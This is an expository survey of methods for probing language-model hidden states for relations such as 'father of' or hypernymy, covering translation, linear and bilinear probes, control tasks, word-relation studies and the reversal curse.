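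The translation probe models a relation as a single vector $v$ that shifts every subject $s$ to its object $o$, so that $s + v = o$. Researchers estimate $v$ by averaging $o - s$ over known facts. The probe works if the shift from FRANCE to PARIS also leads from ITALY to ROME, in which case subtracting $v$ leads from the capital back to the country.

This goes wrong for a relation that holds exactly both ways. If Ann's spouse is Tom and Tom's spouse is Ann, then

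$$s + v = o \quad \text{and} \quad o + v = s \quad \Rightarrow \quad s + 2v = s \quad \Rightarrow \quad v = 0$$

and Ann and Tom must have identical hidden states. Real states won't be identical, but if the training data contain every marriage in both orders, each couple contributes $o - s$ and $s - o$, and the average is still exactly zero. The probe then looks for whoever has the state most similar to Ann's, which is just a test of similarity.

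Kim and colleagues found that translation worked only for "husband" and "wife" in their models of invented families. They call these relations symmetric, but the two are inverses, since "husband" leads from the wife to the husband and "wife" leads back. One can therefore have the vector $v$ and the other $-v$, which is consistent with the result above. The vector might represent little more than the difference between a woman's name and a man's.

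A translation probe scores a pair by how close the subject, shifted by $v$, comes to the object: $f(s, o) = -\lVert s + v - o \rVert^2$. The squared lengths cancel in the order gap, leaving $4v \cdot (o - s)$, so order again depends on a single scale. Unlike the side-by-side probe, the translation probe can reject some mismatched pairs, because its score also depends on how far apart the two states are.

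A linear map is more flexible:

$$o = Ws + b$$

Here $W$ is a grid of weights that can stretch, rotate and mix the numbers in $s$, and $b$ is now a constant list of numbers instead of Leo's state. The two states can now differ even when the relation is symmetric. For example, if $W$ swaps the first number with the second and $b$ is zero, $W$ sends $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ back to $(1, 0)$.

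In language models, though, $s$ is usually the subject's state at a middle layer, and $o$ is the final-layer state from which the model produces its answer. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) gives layers 7 and 26 as an example. Because the layers differ, we can't feed $o$ back into the same map, so testing the reverse requires a second map, fitted from the object to the subject.

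Comparing the two maps' accuracies can mislead, because many relations have one answer in one direction and many in the other. In the commonly used dataset, continents have an average of 189 landmarks each. A map can send every landmark to its continent, but no map can send a continent to all its landmarks. The comparison is fairer for one-to-one relations such as capitals.

Hernandez and colleagues (2024) developed a way to get the linear map from the model itself. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, describe the procedure. Researchers choose a few reference subjects, eight in this case, and let the model compute its output state $o_i$ for each. They then calculate how much each number in the output would change if they slightly changed each number in the subject's state $s_i$. These rates of change form a grid called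 the Jacobian, $J_i$. For a new subject, the predicted output is the average of

$$o_i + \beta J_i (s - s_i)$$

over the reference subjects. This starts from the typical answer and corrects it for how the new subject differs from the reference ones. The correction usually comes out too weak, so researchers strengthen it with a factor $\beta$.

The standard measure of success is faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the map and the model give the same top answer. This measure suits a study of belief, because a model can believe something false. Some studies compare the map with the correct answer instead, which confuses what the model represents with what it gets right.

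### The bilinear probe

The bilinear probe scores a pair by multiplying every number in $s$ by every number in $o$, weighting each product and adding up the results:

$$f(s, o) = s^\top M o$$

The grid $M$ contains the weights. Because the probe uses products, it can respond to particular combinations of subject and object, so the proof about Max and Hugo no longer applies. It can also accept that Max is Leo's father and that Leo is Sam's father without accepting that Max is Sam's father.

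Any such grid splits into a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part $A$:

$$M = S + A \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^\top) \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^\top)$$

The transpose $M^\top$ is the same grid with its rows and columns exchanged. The symmetric part contributes equally to both orders, while the antisymmetric part changes sign when we swap the concepts. The order gap is therefore

$$s^\top M o - o^\top M s = s^\top (M - M^\top) o = 2\, s^\top A o$$

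Imagine hidden states with only two numbers, $s = (1, 0)$ and $o = (0, 1)$, and the following weights:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.9 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The pair scores 0.9 in the order $(s, o)$ and 0.1 in the order $(o, s)$, so the order gap is 0.8. The symmetric part contributes 0.5 to both scores. The antisymmetric part adds 0.4 to the first and subtracts 0.4 from the second.

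The fact that Ann is married to Tom belongs entirely in $S$, since a perfect probe for marriage would have no antisymmetric part. So we can't treat $S$ as the association and $A$ as the belief. But a probe with both parts can produce either a large order gap or one near zero, so if the gap is large for fatherhood and near zero for marriage, the formula didn't force that pattern.

Researchers can also measure how much of the grid is symmetric. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, use a score that, apart from a constant factor, is

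$$\frac{\lVert S \rVert^2 - \lVert A \rVert^2}{\lVert M \rVert^2}$$

where $\lVert M \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. It runs from −1 for a purely antisymmetric grid to 1 for a purely symmetric one, and it is about 0.22 in the example. The order gap is still the better measure for a given pair, because some of the weights may apply to combinations of numbers that don't occur in real hidden states.

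A bilinear probe can still end up measuring generality. Suppose all the hidden states share a common component $m$, so that $s = m + s'$ and $o = m + o'$. The order gap becomes

$$2\, s^\top A o = 2\, m^\top A (o' - s') + 2\, s'^\top A o'$$

The first term is the single scale from the simpler probes, and only the second depends on the combination of subject and object. Researchers can remove the first term by subtracting the average hidden state from every state before they fit the probe. They should also fit a side-by-side probe to the same pairs. If that probe produces nearly the same order gaps, the bilinear probe has probably detected only a difference between the two words.

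The other risk is that the probe has too many weights. To fit a bilinear probe, Kim and colleagues label every possible pair of people 1 if the relation holds and 0 if it doesn't, then choose the $M$ that minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. Each hidden state in their small models has 896 numbers, so $M$ has about 800,000 weights for each relation. Ten examples weren't enough to fit it. In a model whose states have 4,096 numbers, $M$ would have almost 17 million weights. A probe that large might learn a great deal by itself, so it needs control tasks.

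### Testing for an inverse relation

If $M$ is a good probe for "father of", its transpose should be a good probe for "child of" when the father is the only parent in the data. This follows from an identity:

$$s^\top M o = o^\top M^\top s$$

The score stays the same if we transpose $M$, exchanging its rows and columns, and also swap the two people. Kim and colleagues used this as a test. For example, they checked whether the transposed probe for "husband" could find people's wives.

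If researchers use one hidden state per person and the same penalty for both relations, the test can't reveal anything that fitting a separate probe for "wife" wouldn't. Each "wife" fact in the data is a "husband" fact in reverse, so transposing everything in the fitting problem for "husband" gives exactly the fitting problem for "wife". The best probe for "wife" must therefore be the transpose of the best probe for "husband".

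The test becomes informative if researchers label the pairs with the model's own answers, because the algebra then no longer guarantees success. They would ask the model who each person's father is, fit $M$ to those answers, and then check whether $M^\top$ predicts whom the model names when asked for a person's child. A model with the reversal curse might answer the questions about fathers but fail the ones about children, and the transposed probe would then mispredict the model's answers. Another option that removes the guarantee is to fit $M$ to hidden states from prompts about fathers and test it on states from prompts about children.

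### Where to take the hidden states

Names and concepts often span several tokens. Researchers usually take the hidden state of the last one because, in a decoder-only model (the usual chatbot design), each token's hidden state is computed without the tokens that follow it.

The last token can still represent the wrong thing. Rohweder and colleagues examined what their model associated with the names in a standard dataset. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five words included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust". They attribute this to Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the model produced "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. If a probe fails on such a name, the model may be representing someone or something else. Researchers should first prompt the model to describe each concept and drop those it misidentifies.

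A similar problem arises when a probe predicts only the first token of an answer. In the same dataset, 29 of the 69 universities start with "University", and the model gave that as the first token for 54 of 91 people. A probe can therefore score well without identifying anyone's university. Answers whose first tokens are all different are safer.

The best layer is often somewhat past the middle. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, probed five pretrained models at every layer and found that facts were usually easiest to read 50% to 80% of the way through. Researchers should choose the layer on one set of pairs and report results on another. For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues tried six layers with six values of $\beta$ and kept whichever of the 36 combinations did best on the same subjects they used for evaluation. The results are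 therefore an in-sample estimate, as they acknowledge, and probably overstate how well the maps would do on new subjects.

The choice of prompt matters even more, because it determines whether the formulas above apply at all. They assume that Max has the same hidden state in both orders. This is true if each name appears in its own prompt, such as "Max is known for", but not if both names appear in one sentence. In "Max is the father of Leo", the model computes Leo's state using Max's, but computes Max's state before it reaches Leo. Write $b_a$ for Leo's state after Max, and $a_b$ for Max's state after Leo. For the two sentences, cosine similarity now gives

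$$\cos(a, b_a) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(b, a_b)$$

which will generally differ, although the cosine itself is symmetric. The order has entered through the prompt. A side-by-side probe could likewise produce an order gap just by detecting which name came second.

Researchers should therefore test both orders in separate prompts and balance them with the inverse wording, as in the four father-and-son sentences used earlier to define the order gap. They should use marriages as the baseline. None of the studies discussed here includes this full comparison, so we don't know how large a gap would remain in a typical model.

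Even a clear gap from such sentences shows only that the model represents who has which role in the text it has just read, which it would also do for a false sentence. To find out what the model has stored, researchers need separate prompts for each concept, or a prompt that stops before the second one, such as "The father of Leo is". A sensible plan is to start with separate prompts and a bilinear probe, then use full sentences to test whether the model treats true and false claims differently.

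Models that read in both directions, such as BERT, avoid part of the problem because each name's state can draw on the other name. There is some evidence that their weights also differ from those of next-word models. In a model's attention layers, a bilinear score $x_i^\top W x_j$ determines how much one token draws on another. Saponati and colleagues argue mathematically that training a model to fill in hidden words pushes $W$ towards symmetry, whereas training it to predict the next word doesn't. They measured $W$ in many existing models, including BERT, GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral, and found more symmetry in those that read in both directions. But $W$ governs attention between tokens, so an asymmetric $W$ doesn't mean that the model holds one-way beliefs. A next-word model could have very asymmetric weights and still link TOUCAN and GREEN only by association.

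### Linear decoding in recent work

Most recent work on relations in pretrained models uses linear maps from the subject's state. These maps often work, but it isn't clear that they detect relations.

Ravfogel and colleagues offer an explanation of why they work, proving that a small transformer can store facts by building each subject's state as a sum of its attributes, with one component for each relation. A later part of the network then selects the component needed to answer the question. On this account, the state for "toucan" would contain GREEN as a colour and South America as a habitat before anyone asks about either.

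The experiments testing this used single-layer models trained on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with between 2 and 16 relations. When the models were large enough to store all the facts, linear maps could read nearly every attribute from the subject's state. Changing the component for one relation changed the model's answer about that relation and left its other answers mostly unchanged. In models that were too small, 78% to 84% of errors gave the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation, like answering "South America" when asked for a toucan's colour. Chance would produce 0.37%. The errors look like those of a system that associates toucans with both South America and their colour, but doesn't distinguish which relation each attribute belongs to.

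The evidence from pretrained models is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted linear maps from the subject's state to the weights the model uses to produce the answer's first token. They measured success by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, the average across the five models was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. On a separate benchmark drawn from Wikipedia, the right answer came first for 53% to 55% of facts in three models. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right for 14% to 18%. These results show that the information is there, but only the small models provide evidence from intervention that the network selects its answer this way.

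Linear maps work better for some relations than for others. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, Rohweder and colleagues found that a map for countries' capitals agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, but a map for people's fathers only 7.5% of the time. To test whether they could predict these differences without using the relation, they put each subject into the prompt "… is known for" and used averaged Jacobians to see which words its hidden state made the model ready to produce. They then checked how high the model's answer to the actual question ranked among those words. Across 28 relations, the typical rank had a correlation of 0.74 with how often the linear map agreed with the model. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

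This makes it harder to treat a successful linear map as evidence of belief. The map seems to work best when the subject alone already makes the model likely to produce the answer, which is roughly how an association would behave. Its success also correlates with word frequency in the training text. In OLMo, faithfulness had a correlation of 0.57 with the frequency of the objects, and 0.48 with $P(o \mid s) - P(s \mid o)$, the difference between how well each concept predicts the other. This difference is close to the asymmetry that word frequency can create without any belief.

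In a further experiment that complicates this picture, Rohweder and colleagues split the linear map's prediction into a constant shared by all subjects and a term that depends on the subject. They tested 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The complete map for capitals was right for 12 of them, and it was still right for 12 when they replaced its subject term with the one from the map for largest cities. The constant alone gave no correct answers. So the constant seems to specify that the answer should be a capital, while the subject term carries the information the model has about the country. Putting the capitals map's subject term into the map for largest cities reduced that map's correct answers from 12 to 8.

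If that is right, $W$ may contain little about the relation itself. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The three maps for the gender people associate with a characteristic, a university degree and an occupation were largely interchangeable, with about 65% accuracy in any combination. The maps for the colour of a fruit's inside and outside were also interchangeable, although both were right only about 30% of the time. A watermelon is red inside and green outside, so a map that doesn't distinguish these relations gives colours associated with watermelons without specifying which part has which colour. Christ and colleagues call such maps "property extractors".

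Linear maps aren't always this coarse. In the same study, a compact network that generates maps learned arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", and its maps for relations it hadn't trained on were right 96% of the time on average. The maps have to be specific to each relation, since "plus 6" takes 13 to 19 and "minus 3" takes it to 10. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) used a different probe, based on how far one set of probabilities is from another, and also found that models encode relations in a largely linear way, especially verb tense. According to Rohweder and colleagues, its results varied with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation, so researchers should try several wordings before concluding that a model lacks a link.

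For pairs like Max and Leo, a linear map is most useful for finding a layer where the model has information about the subject. The bilinear probe is better suited to measuring the order gap. The table compares the probes when each concept's state comes from a separate prompt:

| Probe | Order gap | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Always 0 | How closely related two concepts are | Any effect of order |
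| Linear, on $a - b$, no bias | $2w \cdot (a - b)$ | Which concept ranks higher on one scale | That a relation holds both ways |
| Linear, side by side | $(w_1 - w_2) \cdot (a - b)$ | Whether each concept suits its role | Which subject belongs with which object |
| Translation, $s + v = o$ | $4v \cdot (o - s)$ | Whether one shift fits all pairs of a one-way relation | A symmetric relation, except as similarity |
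| Linear map, $o = Ws + b$ | None from a single map | Whether the subject's state makes the object available | Whether the link is a claim or an association |
| Bilinear, $s^\top M o$ | $2\, s^\top A o$ | Whether order matters for a particular pair | Whether the model uses the information as a claim |

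## Probing word relations, with controls

Word relations are convenient for trying out these probes because linguists already know which are symmetric. If "sofa" is a synonym of "couch", then "couch" is a synonym of "sofa", and antonyms such as "day" and "night" work the same way. Other relations run only one way. A robin is a kind of bird and a wall is part of a building, but neither is true in reverse. Linguists call the relation from "robin" to "bird" hypernymy and the reverse hyponymy. The relation from a part to its whole is holonymy, and the reverse is meronymy.

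If a probe is sensitive to the order of a word pair, swapping "robin" and "bird" should change its prediction from hypernymy to hyponymy, while swapping "sofa" and "couch" should not change its prediction. But a probe can classify "robin" and "bird" correctly in both orders without having learned anything about how the two words are related.

### Passing the test with one word

Suppose researchers train a probe to accept a pair if the first word names a kind of the second. Their training data include "robin, animal", "trout, animal" and "spaniel, animal" as correct pairs, and the same pairs in reverse as incorrect ones. The probe could fit all of these examples by accepting any pair with "animal" second and rejecting any pair with "animal" first.

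| Test pair | Correct answer | Answer from the "animal" rule |
|---|---|---|
| beetle, animal | Accept | Accept |
| animal, beetle | Reject | Reject |
| hammer, animal | Reject | Accept |
| oak, plant | Accept | None |

The first two rows would give the probe a very large order gap. Swapping the words doesn't expose the shortcut, because the shortcut depends on order too. Showing that the probe has learned about one word rather than a relation requires a mismatched pair like "hammer, animal", or a pair of entirely new words like "oak, plant".

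Levy and colleagues call this lexical memorisation. To measure it, they trained classifiers that received only the identity of the second word, with no information about its meaning. On the largest of their five datasets, this kind of classifier reached an F1 score of 0.96, and adding word embeddings didn't improve it. On the other four, the embeddings raised the score by 0.07 to 0.16. A probe has to beat this kind of classifier, called a lexical baseline, before we can learn much about the model from the probe's score.

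Researchers can prevent memorisation by dividing the vocabulary into training words and test words before forming pairs. They then have to discard every pair that mixes the two groups, which was about half of each dataset for Levy and colleagues. The division also doesn't stop a probe from recognising general words as a type. Levy and colleagues found that their classifiers relied on neighbouring words such as "any", "every", "other" and "kinds of", which can come before almost any category word. Researchers should therefore also train a probe on the second word's hidden state alone, using the same division of the vocabulary, to see how much the first word adds.

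### Control tasks

A more general worry is that a flexible enough probe could learn almost any labelling. Control tasks address this. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label, kept that label wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

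They tested this on parts of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe got 97.2% right on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Although the two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, the network's result is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network did nearly as well with meaningless labels.

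The bilinear probe, otherwise the best suited to measuring order, also needs checking against a control. On the task of finding which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically, it scored 89.0% against 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6 points. Randomly switching off 40% of its inputs during training (dropout) raised its selectivity to 16.7 and slightly improved its accuracy. Dropout didn't reliably help the neural-network probes. Limiting what a probe can use often worked better. For example, a linear probe restricted to ten combinations of the hidden state's numbers had a selectivity of 33.0 and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy.

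For pairs of words, researchers could give each word a random rank and label each pair by which word ranks higher. This imitates the generality shortcut with a made-up scale. If the probe learns the made-up scale as easily as the real relation, a large order gap on the real relation means little. The test pairs must be new combinations of words from the training set, because a probe can't predict the random rank of a word that was absent from training. Hewitt and Liang's control task has the same limit. If researchers test only on new words, the control score falls to chance and every probe looks selective. They need one split where the training and test sets share words, for the control task, and another where they don't, for the real test.

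Researchers also disagree about how to interpret selectivity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the target property. This seems too strong for relations, because a probe that detects general words could be highly selective without detecting which category a word belongs to. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are quite unlike real language, because the ideal way to solve one is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a random model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily the word can be identified from its hidden states, as well as on the probe's capacity.

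### The relation geometry study

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest to the test we want, *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*. They took nouns from SemCor, a collection of 352 texts in which annotators have marked the sense of each word, and looked up the relations between those senses in the lexical database WordNet. They found about 2.2 million related pairs of word occurrences and added 500,000 random unrelated pairs.

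Several of their choices make the test stricter. They took each word's hidden state from its own sentence and excluded pairs that occurred in the same sentence, so a word has the same hidden state in both orders and the prompt can't introduce an order effect. They kept each pair of senses in only one order, such as "day, night" without "night, day", so the probe couldn't learn from examples that antonymy is symmetric. No word appeared in both training and test data, even in a different form such as the plural. This last precaution matters because, in earlier work on BERT by Ravichander and colleagues (2020), a probe for hypernymy was over 90% accurate when it had seen one of the two words in training, but less than 60% when it had seen neither.

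They compared four sources of word representations. The baseline was fastText, a static embedding. ModernBERT-large, with 395 million parameters, predicts masked words from the text on both sides. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion model that also uses text on both sides, and LLaMA-3.1-8B predicts the next token. The main results use the three language models' final-layer hidden states.

The probe has one bilinear grid of weights for each of the six relations and one for unrelated pairs. It scores a pair with all seven grids and picks the class with the highest score. Cao and colleagues then subtracted the score of an identical probe trained on random vectors, and called the result the controlled score. This removes whatever a probe could achieve just from how common each class is. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, this one keeps the real labels and randomizes the vectors. It can't remove the generality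 shortcut, because random vectors contain no information about whether a word is general.

To measure directionality, they counted the share of pairs that the probe classified correctly in both orders. For "robin" and "bird" it had to answer hypernymy one way and hyponymy the other, and for synonyms it had to answer synonymy both times. In this table, each cell gives the controlled F1 score for recognising the relation, followed by the controlled directionality score:

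| Relation | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy (robin, bird) | 0.12 / 0.06 | 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.18 |
| Hyponymy (bird, robin) | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.20 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.17 |
| Holonymy (wall, building) | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.07 |
| Meronymy (building, wall) | 0.12 / 0.04 | 0.15 / 0.03 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.07 |
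| Synonymy | 0.10 / −0.04 | 0.12 / −0.02 | 0.08 / 0.01 | 0.10 / 0.02 |
| Antonymy | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.07 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.15 / 0.05 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 / – | 0.42 / – | 0.28 / – | 0.46 / – |

In all three language models, every one-way relation was easier to recognise than either symmetric one. Unrelated pairs were the easiest. The scores for actual relations were all low, and the directionality scores were even lower.

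### Whether the probe found order

One-way relations could be easier for the probe to separate than synonyms just because a general word in second place suggests hypernymy. Synonyms have no similar clue, since either word can come first. The F1 scores therefore don't show that language models encode the order of one-way relations.

The probe also learned from far more examples of some relations than others. The data contained 6,123 different word pairs for hypernymy and only 125 for antonymy. Class size can't fully explain the differences in score, because the probe did better on holonymy, with 546 pairs, than on synonymy, with 2,496. But it might help explain the high score for unrelated pairs, of which there were almost 500,000.

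An F1 score reveals little about whether a probe can tell which word in a pair is broader. A probe that recognised every pair in which one word names a kind of the other, but guessed the order at random, would get an F1 score of about 0.5 for both hypernymy and hyponymy. LLaMA's scores were 0.49 and 0.46 before the control was subtracted.

The directionality score is slightly better evidence. If the imaginary probe tossed a new coin for each order, it would be right both times for a quarter of the pairs. For LLaMA, the real probe was also right both times for about a quarter, compared with about 7% for the probe trained on random vectors. The real probe presumably failed to recognise some of the pairs at all, so it must have done better than a coin toss on the rest. LLaMA's hidden states therefore probably contain some information about order.

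That information could still be about single words. Cao and colleagues didn't compare their probe with one that saw only one of the two words, but they did test it on more distant pairs. They trained the probe only on direct pairs such as "robin, bird", then tested it on indirect ones such as "robin, animal", up to nine steps apart in WordNet. If the probe were only comparing how general the words are, distant pairs should have been easier, because they differ more in generality. Instead, LLaMA's controlled score fell with distance and was below zero at nine steps. So the probe's success seems to depend also on how closely the two words are related.

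In another experiment, the researchers removed the word itself from the hidden states by using the state of the token just before it. LLaMA's directionality score for hypernymy dropped by 0.17 on average, nearly all of it. Removing the sentence's real context lowered the score by only 0.02. The information about order therefore comes almost entirely from the words themselves rather than from how the sentences use them.

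The results so far are consistent with a model that associates ROBIN with BIRD and separately represents BIRD as the more general concept. A probe could combine the two to answer correctly in both orders, even if the model did not represent the claim that robins are birds. Mismatched pairs of closely related words, such as "robin, fish", would be a better test. In this pair, a specific word still comes before a general one and both name animals, but the claim that robins are fish is false.

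The low directionality scores for synonyms and antonyms don't show that order matters for them. A pair counts only if the probe recognises the relation in both orders, so a relation that it rarely recognises can't score well. On antonyms, fastText's directionality score of 0.12 is close to its F1 score of 0.16, which suggests that when the probe recognised a pair in one order, it usually recognised it in the other too.

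The ranking of the relations also depends on the set-up. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 pairs per relation and likewise kept the training and test words separate. At the best layer for each relation, accuracy was 98% for antonyms, 93% for random pairs, 84% for hyponyms, 75% for hypernyms and 74% for synonyms. The easiest relation, antonymy, is symmetric. Unlike Cao and colleagues, they put both words in one sentence, such as "Consider A and B together", and averaged the hidden states of all its tokens, so the model could process the words together. They also had many more antonyms to train on. Some antonyms may be easy to spot from their form, like "ability" and "inability", and separating the training and test words doesn't prevent this. So we can't say that language models generally encode one-way relations better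 than symmetric ones.

### Directional inference between sentences

Earlier work on sentences found the same shortcut. "John shopped in IKEA" implies "John went to IKEA", but not the reverse, whereas "arrived at" and "got to" imply each other. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022) tested whether RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, could learn the difference. The researchers fine-tuned the model, which changes its parameters, rather than probing fixed hidden states. They used a directional set, in which the model had to tell one-way implications from their reversals, and a symmetric set, in which it had to tell paraphrases from unrelated sentences.

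On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the model scored 82.9 on the directional set and 79.1 on the symmetric one. But training on one set barely helped with the other, where the scores were 9.9 and 0.2, perhaps just because the two tasks are different. More worryingly, a model that saw the word "true" in place of the first sentence still scored 48.9 on the directional set. Since the set contains each pair in both orders, the model could have applied the "animal" rule to verbs, learning that vague claims like "went to" are more likely to follow from other claims than specific ones like "shopped in" are.

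The researchers also tried to distinguish one-way implications from paraphrases, which is harder to do with shortcuts. RoBERTa scored 26.9, and it still scored 19.8 when they gave it every pair in both orders at once so that it couldn't use order. They concluded that its apparent success overstated its ability, but acknowledged that subtracting one score from another wouldn't measure its real ability.

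This is now mostly of historical interest. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) repeated the check on four newer models by replacing the first sentence with an irrelevant truth. In almost every case, the models correctly answered that the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it. But about a tenth of their contradiction judgements changed when the researchers swapped the sentences, even though contradiction doesn't depend on order.

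Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) report much larger inconsistencies in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*. They gave five open models sentences, such as one about "Niels Bohr and his son Aage", and asked for the relation from one person to the other, then in the opposite direction. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.7% in the first direction and 67.3% in the second, though I would be cautious about these numbers.

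Efeoglu and Paschke give "child" as the example answer for the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr, but some of their prompts define "child" to mean that the first person has the second as a child, which would make "father" correct. Mistral-7B scored about 2% in both directions, far below chance for three options. It may have consistently chosen the inverse relation, in which case it was tracking the order of the two people but using the opposite convention from the answer key.

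### How people compare

Low scores for symmetric relations are easier to interpret next to human ones. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, gave 48 people and six models the same unfinished sentences, such as "a wall is a part of a…". This tests what people and models produce, and involves no hidden states. For symmetric relations, a pair counted as a success only if each word elicited the other among the top five answers:

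| | Antonymy | Synonymy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Llama-70B, the best model | 0.67 | 0.34 |

The models did clearly worse than people, and larger models didn't always do better. BERT-large scored 0.28 on synonyms, while the much larger Llama-8B scored 0.21. But people scored only 0.65 on synonyms, and they presumably know that if "sofa" means the same as "couch", then "couch" means the same as "sofa". A word often has several synonyms, which compete for the five places, while the words in this study had an average of only 1.1 listed antonyms. A model can also fail because it hasn't learned the pair in either direction. The score therefore measures how reliably each word brings up the other, and a low score isn't evidence that a model or a person treats synonymy as one-way.

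## Testing whether a model can infer the reverse of a fact

"Sofa" and "couch" occur in both orders in ordinary text, so a model may link them both ways only because it has seen both orders. Learning a new fact in one order and then using it in the other is harder. Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 experiments that language models failed at this almost completely, and they named the failure the reversal curse.

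### The original experiment and what has changed

Berglund and colleagues invented facts about celebrities, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. For 30 of these facts, the training text gave the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", and for another 30 it gave the name first. They worded each fact in 30 ways without changing its order and trained GPT-3 further on the sentences.

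When a question followed the trained order, the largest version of GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. When the question reversed the order, those rates fell to 0.0% for names and 0.1% for descriptions. Given a description, the model also assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name, so there was no sign that it favoured the right answer without producing it. Using larger models didn't help, and neither did training on other facts in both orders.

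The models could infer the reverse of a fact when the fact was in the prompt, but not when they had only learned it in training.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the child when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This test is weaker evidence, because they couldn't check how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text, and people write far more about Tom Cruise than about his mother.

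Researchers have since reduced the problem by changing how models are trained. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names kept intact, and got much better results on reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that changing the training data alone can be enough to reduce the problem, even in a one-layer model.

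More recent models still have a milder version of the curse. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing answer. They asked about the stored facts in both orders. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original order and 74% of reversed ones, and all but one of the other models also did worse on reversed questions. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than the others.

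Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have a two-way link and only have trouble recalling it, but a one-way link could also explain the results. Suppose a model has stored that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but only in that order. The model may not come up with Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there. If Oasis is one of the options, though, the model can start from each band and see which one leads to the Boardwalk. Reasoning could help in the same way if the model lists several Manchester bands and considers each in turn.

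### Filling in the missing parents

Kim and colleagues combined a reversal test with probes in a study of invented families. They trained models from scratch, so they knew exactly which facts each model had seen.

They created 1,000 families of ten people, all with the same family tree. Two pairs of grandparents each have a son and a daughter. The daughter from one side marries the son from the other, and they have a son and a daughter. Eight relations (husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister) give 36 facts per family. Each fact is written as a plain sentence such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott Wall", which means that Emily's husband is Curtis.

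The training text contained all 36 facts for half the families, but Kim and colleagues left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers for the other half. For example, the text for one of these families included the fact that Jacob's son is Dalton, but not that Dalton's father is Jacob. To infer the missing facts, a model had to learn from the complete families how the relations connect to one another.

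The 27 models each had about 206 million parameters. They differed only in their random seed and in the strength of weight decay, for which Kim and colleagues tried nine values from 0 to 6. Weight decay shrinks every parameter at each training step, by at most about 0.03% at a strength of 1, so parameters stay large only if they keep helping to reduce the error.

Every model learned its training facts perfectly. With weight decay below 1, all of them did badly on the missing parents. With stronger decay, some models got nearly all the parents right, but others still failed, even with the same weight decay.

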